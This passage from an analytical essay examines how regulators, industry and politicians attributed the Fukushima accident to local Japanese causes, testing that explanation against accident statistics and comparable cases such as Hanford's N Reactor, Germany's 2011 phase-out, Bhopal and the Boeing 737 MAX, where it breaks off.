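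In NRC (2011), a draft file of questions and answers dated 2 a.m. on 17 March, the commission's own staff wrote a public answer to each question and left space below it for "additional, technical, non-public information". One question was whether the earthquake had changed their view of the risk. Their public answer was that it had not changed their view of the earthquake hazard at American plants, and that it was too early to know the engineering lessons. In the non-public note, they wrote that "we may need to seriously relook at common cause failures", in which one event disables several safeguards at once, and gave dam failures and tsunamis as examples.

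Another question was whether American plants could lose power as the Japanese plant had. The public answer described the rules that required every plant to prepare for a blackout. The non-public note added that some plants kept safety equipment below sea level and relied on watertight doors or pumps to keep it dry. It also said that overflowing rivers could bring in an "insurmountable volume of water".

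Most of the non-public spaces in this file held only technical references or the word "none", and the staff planned to say openly that the Japanese reactors were similar to several American ones. Some answers were still blank, including the one to why the same thing could not happen in the United States, but the draft was written in the middle of the night. Still, where the two versions differed on flooding and loss of power, the causes that mattered most at Fukushima, the public one was more reassuring.

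Gregory Jaczko, the commission's chairman, noted the differences between Japanese and American plants at the White House on 14 March, though he declined to speculate about how the accident would end. On 30 March he told a Senate subcommittee that, since the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American plants had been required to keep equipment ready for a large fire or explosion, whatever its cause. William Levis, an electricity executive speaking for the Nuclear Energy Institute, told the same hearing that American plants could now cope with severe accidents "such as aircraft impact" and the loss of all power from outside the plant and from its emergency generators.

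Levis's sentence matched one in the commission's draft of 17 March almost word for word. The commission's staff had listed the institute's website among the sources for their questions and answers, so the wording probably passed from the industry to its regulator. In Britain, an official had asked companies for material to put into government statements, whereas the American regulator seems to have got the industry's wording without needing to ask for it.

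Some of the commission's experts doubted that the equipment would work. In *Internal NRC Documents Reveal Doubts about Safety Measures*, Lyman (2011) published emails that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had requested a month before the Fukushima accident. The emails were about a study of what would happen if Peach Bottom, another Mark I plant in Pennsylvania, lost all power and its batteries ran out. The researchers assumed that operators could keep a cooling system running without batteries. In July 2010 a staff member reported the objection that such strategies "have really not been reviewed to ensure that they will work".

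Lyman has long criticised the commission, and the emails show that its experts disagreed but do not prove that the equipment would have failed. However, the objectors included the experts responsible for Peach Bottom, and they had raised their doubts before Fukushima, so they were not speaking with hindsight. Americans who heard that their plants were better prepared than Japan's would have wanted to know about the dispute.

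Jaczko's position was more complicated than his testimony suggests. The commission had told Americans in Japan to stay 50 miles from the damaged plant, although its standard emergency zone in the United States was 10 miles. When reporters asked him about this at the Indian Point plant near New York City, he replied, according to ABC7 New York, that the situation in Japan was specific to what had happened there, but that he would recommend a wider evacuation in America if an accident required it. In February 2012, when the commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia, he cast the only vote against, because the licences did not require the owners to adopt the lessons of Fukushima.

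### Blaming the regulator and the operator

As investigators learned more, explanations shifted from natural causes to human ones. Foreign critics stressed that Japan's main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and often contrasted this arrangement with the American one. The New York Times ran a long article headlined "Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant".

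TEPCO's record gave people reasons to see the accident as a Japanese failure. The company had admitted falsifying reports to regulators in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998 and committing fraud in safety inspections in 1993 and 1994, according to *Fukushima Report Questions US Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014), a Science 2.0 article on the findings of an American expert committee. Japanese officials also criticised TEPCO, including Haruki Madarame, the head of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, who faulted it for denying that it could have anticipated the flood.

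Madarame's criticism conflicts with King's remark that the tsunami was extremely unlikely, because TEPCO cannot be blamed for failing to foresee a wave that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Yet a foreign government could take comfort from either account, since both placed the danger in Japan, either off its coast or in one of its companies. The negligence account is a compliance defence, and it is also a relevance defence when the speaker assumes that people at home follow the rules.

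### "Made in Japan"

In July 2012 the Diet's commission of inquiry called the accident "man-made". Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further in his preface to the English version of the report, calling the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". According to the report, as quoted by Downer, the accident's "fundamental causes" lay in the "ingrained conventions of Japanese culture". Kurokawa listed these as obedience, reluctance to question authority, attachment to the group and insularity. He added that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

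In the preface to the Japanese version, Kurokawa instead criticised a narrower group, the elite who rose by seniority through ministries and companies and came to put their organisations' interests first. The two prefaces overlap, but only the English one encouraged readers to attribute the accident to Japanese culture, which is harder to reform than an elite.

Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studied Japan, argued in the Financial Times that month that if culture explains how people behaved, nobody has to take responsibility for it. His objection is strong, because the commission had found that particular officials and managers made particular decisions. The cultural explanation is also hard to reconcile with the finding that electricity companies had captured their regulators. A habit of obeying authority might explain why junior staff kept quiet, but not why the authorities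 gave way to the companies they were supposed to control.

Kurokawa was criticising his own country, and his commission wanted Japan to change. He had not investigated whether American or British regulators were any less deferential, but a foreign reader could still take his criticism as a reason to change nothing at home, much as Viscount Davidson had used Soviet assurances about Chernobyl in 1986.

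### A preventable accident

James Acton and Mark Hibbs made a more careful case in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a March 2012 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. They argued that the plant would have survived if its owner, TEPCO, and its regulator had kept up with the best international practice. TEPCO had paid too little attention to evidence of huge tsunamis in the region's past and had not followed up computer simulations suggesting that it had underestimated the danger. The regulator had failed to check the company's work. TEPCO could have moved the emergency generators and batteries uphill or sealed them in watertight rooms. Acton and Hibbs thought that plants in several European countries were already better protected against flooding.

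Acton and Hibbs concluded that the accident "does not reveal a previously unknown fatal flaw associated with nuclear power". Downer classes their argument mainly as a compliance defence. It also contains a redemption defence, because they recommended that every country periodically reassess its plants as best practice improved. Downer acknowledges that they did not regard all the failings as distinctively Japanese.

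Other countries can check this explanation more easily than Kurokawa's. They can find out whether a plant's generators are above the highest plausible flood level and when anyone last recalculated that level. But Acton and Hibbs compared Fukushima Daiichi with the best practice abroad, not with the average foreign plant. Their report could reassure a foreign government only if that country's plants had met the same standard before March 2011.

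## Was Fukushima a Japanese failure?

To judge how far the Fukushima accident was a Japanese failure, we have to ask whether each failure involved could have happened elsewhere.

### How the reactors melted

The earthquake struck at 2.46 p.m. on 11 March 2011. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and their control rods went in automatically. According to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), the earthquake destroyed all six power lines to the plant, but the emergency diesel generators started. About 45 minutes later the tsunami arrived. It wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors and from most of the generators, and eleven of the twelve generators then in service failed. It also flooded the batteries of reactors 1 and 2, and the equipment engineers could have used to connect power from outside.

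Fuel damage began in reactor 1 three or four hours after the earthquake. It began later in reactors 2 and 3, which had pumps driven by their own steam, after about 77 hours in reactor 2 and 43 hours in reactor 3. The overheated fuel rods produced hydrogen, which collected in the buildings around reactors 1 and 3 and exploded. Some hydrogen may also have passed through a shared vent from reactor 3 to the reactor 4 building, which exploded although the reactor was not running.

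### The flood

Most of the evidence for a Japanese cause concerns the flood. The plant's licence was based on a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres, the height of the tsunami that reached the Fukushima coast after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO voluntarily raised the figure to 5.7 metres, which was 1.4 metres above the seawater pumps. The regulator neither reviewed TEPCO's analysis nor changed the licence.

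Japanese researchers were meanwhile finding layers of sediment suggesting that huge tsunamis had struck the region about once every thousand years, most recently in 869. In 2008 TEPCO simulated a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and the preliminary results suggested that the company had badly underestimated the danger. TEPCO doubted the results and planned to check them, but apparently never did. It told the regulator about the results on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami about 13 metres high reached the plant, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea.

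Acton and Hibbs admit that such warnings are easier to spot afterwards. Japanese seismologists had expected a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off that coast. The one that came was magnitude 9.0 and released about 180 times as much energy. But TEPCO did not need to foresee an earthquake of that size to take the sediment seriously. The IAEA had also called for computer modelling of tsunamis since 1983, but Japan's main guide for reviewing reactor designs, last updated in 1990, did not mention tsunamis.

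Three other Japanese nuclear plants on the same coast, however, survived the tsunami. At Onagawa, about 75 miles north of Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami devastated the town, and the power station lost four of its five lines to the grid. The station escaped serious damage because a civil engineer at Tohoku Electric who knew the local danger had insisted, before construction, on a higher site farther from the sea. Even if Japanese culture discourages people from questioning authority, this engineer demanded an expensive change and got it.

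At Tokai-2, about 100 miles south of Fukushima Daiichi, the owner was partway through protecting two pits that held seawater pumps when the tsunami hit. Water got into the pit where workers had not yet sealed the gaps around the pipes, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. The finished pit stayed dry, which saved the other two generators.

TEPCO also owned Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, so the company's character cannot explain why only one of the two plants melted down. Daini stood 12 metres above the sea and the tsunami there was only 9 metres high, though water still flooded the site. At Daiichi, waves reflected from the land had reinforced the largest wave. George Monbiot cited Daini's survival as evidence for newer reactors, but the smaller wave and higher ground may have mattered more.

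These plants support a local explanation of the flood, but one specific to the site and TEPCO's decisions about it rather than to Japan as a whole. The Japanese system allowed TEPCO to be careless even though Tohoku Electric was careful. That was a serious fault in the regulator, since a plant's safety should not depend on whether its owner happens to employ the right engineer.

The United States also once had a weak nuclear regulator. *Nuclear Regulation in the United States and a Possible Framework* (Bevelacqua, 2013) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, withheld from Congress test results that cast doubt on emergency cooling systems. Congress split up the commission in 1974. Japan was only making a similar change in 2012, so the two countries did differ in this respect when the tsunami came.

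Its successor as regulator, the NRC, was independent but not reliably vigilant. A fault similar to the one at Three Mile Island had occurred earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the NRC did not warn other plants. In February 1983 a reactor at Salem, in New Jersey, failed to shut down automatically. The NRC let it restart without investigating, and it failed in the same way three days later.

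### What other countries shared

French engineers had also underestimated a flood. In December 1999 a storm surge at high tide overwhelmed the defences of the Blayais nuclear plant, flooded two units, cut part of the plant's power supply and blocked the road to the site. No reactor melted down, but regulators ordered all nineteen French nuclear stations to reassess their flood protection. The improvements took seven years and cost €110 million. Japanese experts knew about the Blayais flood, and Japan belonged to an international agency that studied it, but the experts did not rigorously re-examine Japan's own plants.

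The flood at Blayais shows that engineers in other countries could misjudge flood risk too, but also that Japan neglected a warning that France acted on. After Fukushima, French regulators prepared about a hundred new rules, and the state electricity company faced costs of some €10 billion, about ninety times what it had spent after Blayais. Some of that spending may reflect public alarm, but it also suggests that French plants still had weaknesses.

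After the water disabled the generators, much of what followed could have happened in other countries. From 1988 the NRC required American plants to withstand a complete loss of alternating current for four to eight hours. European safety experts told Acton and Hibbs that the Fukushima reactors probably met this standard, which was far too low for a blackout that lasted days. An American expert thought the emergency equipment American plants acquired after September 2001 might have saved the Japanese reactors, although some NRC specialists had doubted it would work.

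Some European plants were clearly better protected. German reactors had extra generators in bunkers, and the Olkiluoto plant in Finland kept its generators well above the highest flood its designers had allowed for. But Germany did not require a second way to remove a reactor's heat if the normal supply of cooling water failed, and no operating reactor in France had one. At Fukushima, losing the seawater pumps would have stopped the normal cooling systems from disposing of the heat even if the electricity had stayed on.

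The reactor model was American. Downer points out that 23 American plants used the same General Electric Mark I, which American authorities had assessed and approved several times. Taiwan's Chinshan plant had reactors of essentially the same design as reactors 2 and 3 at Fukushima. Its builders put the plant 12 metres above the sea, with spare gas-turbine generators at 22 metres and reservoirs of cooling water at 62 metres. A 13-metre tsunami could have reached the main buildings but not the spare generators or the water. Fukushima, which Monbiot called a "crappy old plant", could therefore have been much safer even with its old reactors.

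American precautions against hydrogen would not have prevented the explosions at Fukushima. The nitrogen that the NRC required protected only the inside of the containments, and the hydrogen exploded in the buildings around them.

American operators were not clearly better prepared for a meltdown. Training in the severe-accident guidelines was voluntary, and a 2011 audit found that plants had largely neglected them, according to Downer. That year the NRC also concluded that its assessments "do not adequately weigh the risk" of threats to emergency generators.

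The man who led work on a 2011 NRC report on flooding claimed that the Oconee plant in South Carolina would almost certainly melt down if a dam upstream failed, and that an accident of this kind was hundreds of times more likely than the tsunami that hit Japan. This is one man's estimate, but he was describing much the same chain of failures as at Fukushima, without an earthquake or an ocean. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) proposed equally general remedies for long blackouts, such as sturdier power supplies and a way to keep adding water to the reactor for longer.

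A Japanese company and a Japanese regulator left the plant exposed to a risk of flooding that better practice might well have revealed. But if the same flood had hit an American plant of the same type, its operators would probably have been in similar trouble.

### Counting the accidents

When people decide that an accident had local causes, they usually stop counting it as evidence about reactors in general, which can greatly change estimates of risk. Before 2011, according to Downer, experts often put the chance of a severe accident at one in 100,000 for each year that a reactor operates.

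Acton and Hibbs calculated that there had been one major release of radiation for about every 7,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). There had been two such releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the world's civilian reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number over that time was 0.15, so there would most likely have been none.

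There had been three accidents, twenty times the expected number. This counts Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident because a single tsunami caused them all, a choice that also favours the industry. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a full risk assessment of a site with several reactors should cover the risks to all of them together. An assessor who considers each reactor separately can easily miss an event that disables them all.

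If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly n accidents is e^(−m) × m^n ÷ n!, where m is the expected number. With m = 0.15, the chance of three or more accidents through bad luck alone is about one in 2,000. Now suppose somebody excludes the accidents one by one, arguing that each was different.

| Accidents still counted | Number | Chance of at least this many if the estimate was right |
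|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | About 1 in 100 |
| Fukushima only | 1 | About 1 in 7 |
| None | 0 | Certain |

By the last row, every accident has been removed and no evidence against the estimate remains. The same would be true of an estimate of one in a million, so anyone who removes every accident in this way can never discover that an estimate was too low.

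A record without accidents would not do much to support the estimate either. Even if all 15,000 reactor-years had passed without an accident, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about one in 5,000. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 accident-free reactor-years, twenty times as many as the world had. Anyone who dismisses all three accidents must therefore base their trust in the estimate on the engineers' calculations, which the accidents called into question.

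It can still be right to exclude an accident from the count. The RBMK had physical faults that light-water reactors lacked, and engineers could identify the affected reactors before an accident. But anyone who excludes Chernobyl for this reason should also exclude all the years that RBMKs ran safely. That lowers the expected number of accidents and makes the remaining two slightly more surprising.

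Fukushima is harder than Chernobyl to exclude from nuclear power's safety record, because its reactors were light-water reactors, like most others in the world. If someone excludes it as a Japanese failure but would not have excluded Japanese reactors in 2010, when Japan had an excellent reputation for engineering, they are choosing what to exclude after seeing which reactors failed.

### The engineers' reply

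Apostolakis (2014) raised a serious objection to this kind of arithmetic in *Beware of the Assumptions*, a talk he gave as an NRC commissioner. He argued that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as nominally identical and operating under the same rules. Statisticians call events that can be pooled in this way exchangeable. For example, assassins killed four American presidents between 1789 and 2000, a rate of almost 2 per cent a year, or 48 times a firefighter's annual risk of death at work. Apostolakis denied that a modern president faces that risk.

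Apostolakis also asked his audience to imagine an astronaut about to fly after five similar missions, one of which had failed. The astronaut should presumably worry less if the first mission failed and the next four succeeded than if the most recent one failed. Similarly, Apostolakis argued, Three Mile Island is weak evidence about today's reactors because the NRC changed so much afterwards, including operator training and the rules on hydrogen. After Fukushima, the NRC required plants to prepare for extreme natural events and for accidents at several reactors at once.

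Apostolakis was also right that a few accidents make a small sample. American light-water reactors had run for 3,839 reactor-years with one damaged core, at Three Mile Island, which is a rate of 2.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. The plants' own risk assessments averaged 0.47 per 10,000, between five and six times lower. But a rate calculated from one accident is very uncertain, and Apostolakis put the plausible range between about 0.14 and 7.7 per 10,000, which includes the assessments' average. The American record therefore does not refute the assessments. If their average was correct, the chance of at least one such accident in 3,839 reactor-years was about one in six.

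The worldwide record is harder to dismiss as a small sample. With three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about one accident in 24,000 reactor-years to one in 1,700. Even the lowest rate in that range is four times the figure that experts quoted before 2011. Three accidents are too few to measure the rate precisely, but they cast serious doubt on that figure as an average for the world's reactors.

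Apostolakis's argument about improvements concerns the current risk, because better training and equipment can make future accidents less likely but cannot make an earlier estimate correct. The improvements would have to remove 95 per cent of the risk to bring a rate of one in 5,000 down to one in 100,000. This may be possible, since an IAEA advisory group believed that best practice would make major releases about fifteen times rarer. But the plants would have to follow best practice, and the neglect of American guidelines suggests that some did not. The nuclear industry also made improvements for 25 years after Chernobyl and then had Fukushima, unlike a space programme that failed once at the start.

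Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, explain that Apostolakis was responding to critics who said that probabilistic risk assessments gave much lower accident rates than experience did and had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. He thought that the first criticism was too simple and that the second misunderstood the method. In his talk he said that risk assessments do not "predict" the future but evaluate possible accidents to inform decisions. This is a good reason to keep using them to find a plant's weak points, but a poor defence of the figures when companies quote them to reassure regulators and the public, as Areva did for its EPR.

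### Downer, Perrow and their critics

In Downer's summary, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a very complex system has so many possible combinations of failures that some will happen even if each is a billion-to-one chance. No assessor could list them all, so accidents would still happen even if the industry fixed every known fault. Three Mile Island fits this argument well. As Bevelacqua describes it, a valve stuck open and the instruments indicated that the system was filling with water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

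Fukushima fits Perrow's theory less well, because a single flood disabled the pumps, generators and batteries, and TEPCO's own simulation had pointed to the danger. Perrow's objection to putting many reactors on one site is more relevant, because fragments from the explosion at reactor 1 destroyed the cable and hose that workers had laid to reactor 2.

Acton and Hibbs therefore explain better than Perrow why this plant flooded. They are also right that the accident revealed no new flaw, since engineers had known for decades that floods and blackouts were dangerous. But their own evidence about American blackout rules and European cooling systems suggests that the flaw, though well known, was common to many countries. To show that such accidents are preventable in practice, they would need evidence that owners and regulators usually act on such knowledge before an accident.

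Downer goes too far in the other direction when he says there is every reason to think that other countries would have accepted Fukushima's risk assessment. This is plausible for the reactor, which American authorities had approved, but much less so for the tsunami. After Blayais, some countries required plants to withstand a flood expected only once in 10,000 years. An assessor could hardly have met that standard by relying on the height of a single tsunami in 1960.

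Downer also overstates a point about Chernobyl. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that a meltdown like Three Mile Island was "practically impossible" in an RBMK, and Downer says that Chernobyl soon disproved this. Strictly speaking it did not, because the Chernobyl reactor exploded in a power surge rather than melting down for lack of cooling. The example still helps Downer's case, because even if the official was right about that kind of meltdown, the RBMK was still vulnerable to the accident that happened.

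In the blog post *Is Nuclear Power Safe?*, Collins (2022), who says he spent his working life in the nuclear industry, accuses Downer of holding nuclear engineers to a standard that nobody applies to other engineers. Dams in the United States have failed 1,645 times since 1848, and dam failures in China's Henan province killed an estimated 230,000 people in 1975. Engineers learned from these disasters and kept building dams. Collins asks why doing the same with reactors should count as an excuse.

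This is a fair challenge, particularly since Downer had claimed that governments treat the chance of a dam failing as negligible. Engineers ought to improve a technology after an accident. But Collins concedes Downer's central point about the numbers, that nobody can calculate an accident rate as low as one in a million because nobody can list every way a plant might fail. He guesses the limit is around one in 10,000. If he is right, the figure of one in 100,000 that experts quoted before Fukushima was ten times lower than anyone could reliably calculate.

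Collins partly blames the public, who he says demand absolute assurances and then condemn engineers for giving them. He may be partly right, but public demand does not make the assurances more accurate.

Downer's later work seems to weaken the argument from the accident record. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) argues that reactors are too few and too varied for their record ever to be a statistically significant test of their predicted reliability. Airlines, by contrast, fly large numbers of nearly identical jets, so engineers can check their predictions against experience. Downer is right that no realistic number of years without an accident could confirm a rate of one in 100,000 for a particular reactor design, but a few accidents can discredit so low an estimate. An engineer can still argue that a reactor is much safer than those at Fukushima Daiichi were by pointing to the height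 of its site, the position of its generators and its second source of cooling, all of which other people can inspect.

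## When does a local explanation fail to persuade?

After Chernobyl, most governments acted as though the accident had little bearing on their own reactors. *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) reports that between 1985 and 1990 nuclear power's share of electricity rose from 15.5 to 20.6 per cent in the United States and from 64.8 to 74.5 per cent in France, and that it also rose in West Germany and Japan. Companies had begun building many of the new plants years earlier, but they still finished them after the accident. The Los Angeles Times reported that seven new power reactors began operating in the United States in 1986, the year of the accident.

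A local explanation fails when the people in charge at home, or the people they answer to, stop relying on it and change how they treat their own technology. This happened with an American weapons reactor, German nuclear policy, a chemical company and an airliner.

### The N Reactor

The US Department of Energy owned a reactor that resembled the one at Chernobyl. The N Reactor at Hanford had a graphite moderator and about 1,000 pressure tubes cooled by ordinary water. It produced about a fifth of the plutonium for American nuclear weapons, and its steam generated electricity. Physics Today's *DOE shuts N-Reactor for safety repairs but fears persist* recounts that the department insisted throughout the Chernobyl crisis that all 11 of its reactors were safe as they stood. In July 1986 the department opposed a proposal in Congress to shut the N Reactor until safety reviews were complete, and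 the proposal failed.

The department was right about the most important difference. *Nuclear Safety* (1986), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, found that the N Reactor's power tended to fall when its cooling water grew hotter, whereas the Soviet reactor's power rose. The N Reactor also kept its water under enough pressure to prevent boiling, and had a backup shutdown system that worked by gravity.

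The Soviet reactor was better in other respects. The N Reactor used uranium metal as fuel, which produces more hydrogen on contact with hot water than the oxide fuel at Chernobyl. Its building was designed to withstand only 5 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, compared with 26 at Chernobyl and about 50 at a modern American plant. The building vented steam instead of holding it in, and filtered out radioactive particles.

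The department hired six experts to examine the reactor separately. All six called a Chernobyl-type catastrophe there "impossible" or "not plausible", but each also concluded that even a minor accident might release radioactivity. Two of them, Louis Roddis and Harold Lewis, wanted the department to close the reactor unless national security required the plutonium. Defenders of the reactor pointed to its 23 years without a serious accident. Lewis called that record irrelevant because 23 years was far too short to reveal the probability of a major accident, and no other reactor of its kind existed to provide more data.

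On 12 December 1986 the department announced that it would shut the reactor for six months and spend $50 million on safety improvements. The cost grew to $70 million. In early 1988, with the work two months from completion, the department decided not to restart the reactor.

Accounts differ on why the Hanford reactor closed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial Hanford Reactor to Be Mothballed*, the department said it had enough plutonium for any weapons it could foresee, and closure would save about $150 million in the next year. A new arms treaty with the Soviet Union was also expected to free plutonium from retired missiles. IEER's *To Reprocess or Not to Reprocess*, from an American research group critical of the nuclear weapons programme, attributes the closure to safety problems raised after Chernobyl. The Hanford Site's official history attributes the shutdown to maintenance,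 refuelling and safety upgrades, and mentions neither Chernobyl nor the plutonium surplus.

Chernobyl explains why the reactor was off in 1988, but the plutonium surplus best explains why it was never restarted. The reactor was also worn out. Radiation was making the graphite swell, and officials expected the graphite to reach the roof of its enclosure in the 1990s. GAO had estimated that running the reactor beyond 2000 would require renovations costing up to $1.2 billion. The department would probably have restarted the reactor if it had still needed the plutonium, since it had just paid for repairs.

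Having a graphite core was not enough to get a reactor closed. Fort St. Vrain, a power plant near Denver, also had one, but was cooled with helium. The NRC concluded that it could not have an accident like Chernobyl, and GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1987) found its design significantly different from the Soviet one. Physics Today's *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones* reported that the plant was still running in September 1988, despite frequent breakdowns.

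The same article describes a mistake at a weapons reactor that had no graphite core. In August 1988 operators at Savannah River, in South Carolina, could not get a reactor to sustain a chain reaction because helium-3, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had built up in it. They pulled the control rods further out, much as the Chernobyl crew had done to counteract xenon, and the power surged. One official source said that in the worst circumstances this could have led to a Chernobyl-type calamity. The department later reported that the surge had never exceeded 1 per cent of the authorised power. The incident was minor, but it suggests that people who judged the risk of an American Chernobyl by looking for graphite were checking only one of the causes.

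### Germany in 2011

Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, first responded to Fukushima with a relevance defence. She told reporters that Germans knew how safe their plants were and did not face earthquakes or tidal waves as serious as Japan's. Within days she changed her mind. On 14 and 15 March 2011 she suspended her government's recent decision to extend the lives of German reactors, and the seven oldest shut down for a three-month review.

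Merkel gave her fullest explanation to parliament on 9 June, in *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* ("The path to the energy of the future") (Merkel, 2011). She said that she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she was convinced that, as far as anyone could judge, an accident would not happen in a high-technology country with high safety standards. Now one had happened in Japan, which was such a country. She agreed that Germany would never have a tsunami like Japan's, but said that what mattered was whether politicians could rely on the assumptions and probability calculations behind their decisions.

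Merkel's argument is close to Downer's objection to the relevance defence, because she compared methods of assessment rather than reactors or coastlines. But doubting an estimate does not show how large the true risk is, or whether closing reactors is the best response to it. Merkel applied the same caution to power cuts, which she also called extremely unlikely. She proposed letting the network regulator keep one of the closed nuclear plants in reserve for two winters to guard against them.

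Merkel's argument also left the usual explanation of Chernobyl intact, because it depended on Japan being Germany's equal, which she presumably thought the Soviet Union had not been. Rolf Hempelmann, a Social Democratic member of parliament, thought she had chosen the argument for convenience. In *Interview mit dem Bundestagsabgeordneten Rolf Hempelmann*, published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to his party, he said that the Social Democrats and Greens had already used Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and nuclear waste to justify their own phase-out. A government that had just rejected that policy needed a new reason to adopt it. Hempelmann was a political opponent, but he was right that Merkel had a lot to explain. In 2006, according to the German broadcaster DW, she had said that she would always consider it absurd to close technologically safe nuclear plants.

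Merkel also had to worry about an election on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a large southern state that her Christian Democrats had long governed. Its premier had strongly supported longer lives for reactors. On 12 March, the day after the tsunami, about 60,000 people formed a human chain between two nuclear plants in a protest planned before the accident. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24.2 per cent and could form a majority with the Social Democrats, who had 23.1 per cent, according to DW's *Green victory* (2011). The Christian Democrats fell by 5.2 points to 39 per cent. The Greens had also gained support before Fukushima by opposing Stuttgart 21, an unpopular railway project.

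The timing fits an electoral motive. Merkel announced the moratorium two weeks before the vote, and Hempelmann said the defeat then convinced her coalition that a temporary measure would not be enough. Meyer and Schoen (2015) analysed several surveys and found that Germans became more sceptical of nuclear power after Fukushima, particularly supporters of the governing parties. They concluded that the change of policy could prevent the government from losing votes but could not win it any. So even if Merkel acted only to keep her voters, she did so because the local explanation no longer persuaded them.

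Germany could also act quickly because it had already planned a phase-out, which many Germans supported. A 2002 law had provided for closing all nuclear plants by about 2022, and Merkel's government had overturned that timetable only in the autumn of 2010. Renewable sources had grown from 10 per cent of the electricity supply in 2005 to 20 per cent in 2011, so an industry was ready to replace some of the lost power. After Fukushima, parliament passed a new law by 513 votes to 79 on 30 June 2011 that again set 2022 as the final date.

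German engineers did not reject the local explanation. The Reactor Safety Commission, which advised the government, considered German plants much safer than the Japanese ones and recommended no major change of policy. American and French experts reached similar conclusions about their own plants. The government also appointed an ethics commission, which recommended a phase-out within a decade. The environment ministry (BMU) reports in *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan* that this commission thought the risks of nuclear power might not have changed but people's perception of them had.

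An accident in a peer country is not enough to make a local explanation fail, as France's response to Fukushima shows. Japan was as much France's equal as Germany's, but France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors and kept them running. In one study, French newspapers ran 50 stories on what Fukushima meant for domestic nuclear plants, while German newspapers ran 211. Hoffman and Durlak attribute the German reaction partly to cultural ties with Japan dating from the nineteenth century. This is their least convincing point, because the United States had occupied Japan, rebuilt its institutions and supplied its reactor designs, yet responded much as France did.

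### Bhopal and Institute

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, had to explain a disaster at a factory in Bhopal, India, run by an Indian company in which it held a 50.9 per cent stake. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from the factory. The gas killed more than 2,000 people within days and many thousands more over the following years, though estimates vary widely. Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia.

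Union Carbide stopped making methyl isocyanate at its Institute plant after the Bhopal disaster, spent about $5 million on safety improvements and resumed production in May 1985. Its managers assured Americans that the plant was safe. The company had published its own investigation that March, which found that water had entered a storage tank in Bhopal and set off a runaway reaction. Warren Anderson, the chairman, said the Indian factory should not have been operating in that condition and held its local management responsible for breaking company rules. From 1986 the company argued that a disgruntled worker had let the water in on purpose, which made its explanation even more local.

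Some of the differences between the Bhopal and Institute plants were real. In Bhopal, managers had switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the tank cool, and a flare tower for burning escaping gas was out of service. Institute had computerised monitoring that Bhopal lacked. But there were reasons for doubt before production resumed. The US Environmental Protection Agency had counted 28 small leaks of methyl isocyanate at Institute in the previous five years. In January 1985 a congressman, Henry Waxman, released an internal company report, written three months before the Bhopal disaster, that warned of a possible runaway reaction in Institute's tanks.

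On 11 August 1985 a cloud of aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient, escaped from the Institute plant, and about 135 people needed medical treatment. The company took about 20 minutes to alert the local authorities. It had a new computer system for predicting where a gas cloud would drift, but nobody had programmed it for aldicarb oxime.

This leak did not show that Bhopal could happen in West Virginia, because the chemical was different and far less toxic, and nobody died. But Union Carbide had relied heavily on a compliance defence, and residents now had reason to doubt that its American managers were careful enough. Federal safety inspectors strengthened that doubt in April 1986, when they alleged 221 violations at the plant and proposed a fine of about $1.4 million.

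In October 1986 Congress enacted the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It requires companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they hold, to report accidental releases, and in many cases to publish how much toxic material they emit each year. The law rests on a general explanation of Bhopal, since its premise is that people living near any large chemical plant need to know what is inside.

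It is hard to say how much the Institute leak contributed, because it came only eight months after Bhopal, which alone might have been enough. Unions, firefighters and environmental groups had also campaigned for such laws since the 1970s, and had won them in Philadelphia in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983. Congress was already revising its law on toxic waste sites, and attached the new rules to it. The leak probably made it harder for chemical companies to argue that the problem was peculiar to India.

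The local explanation also failed only partly. The plant at Institute went on making methyl isocyanate for another quarter of a century under a series of owners. In August 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris around a tank of the chemical. Production ended in 2011.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft carried two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

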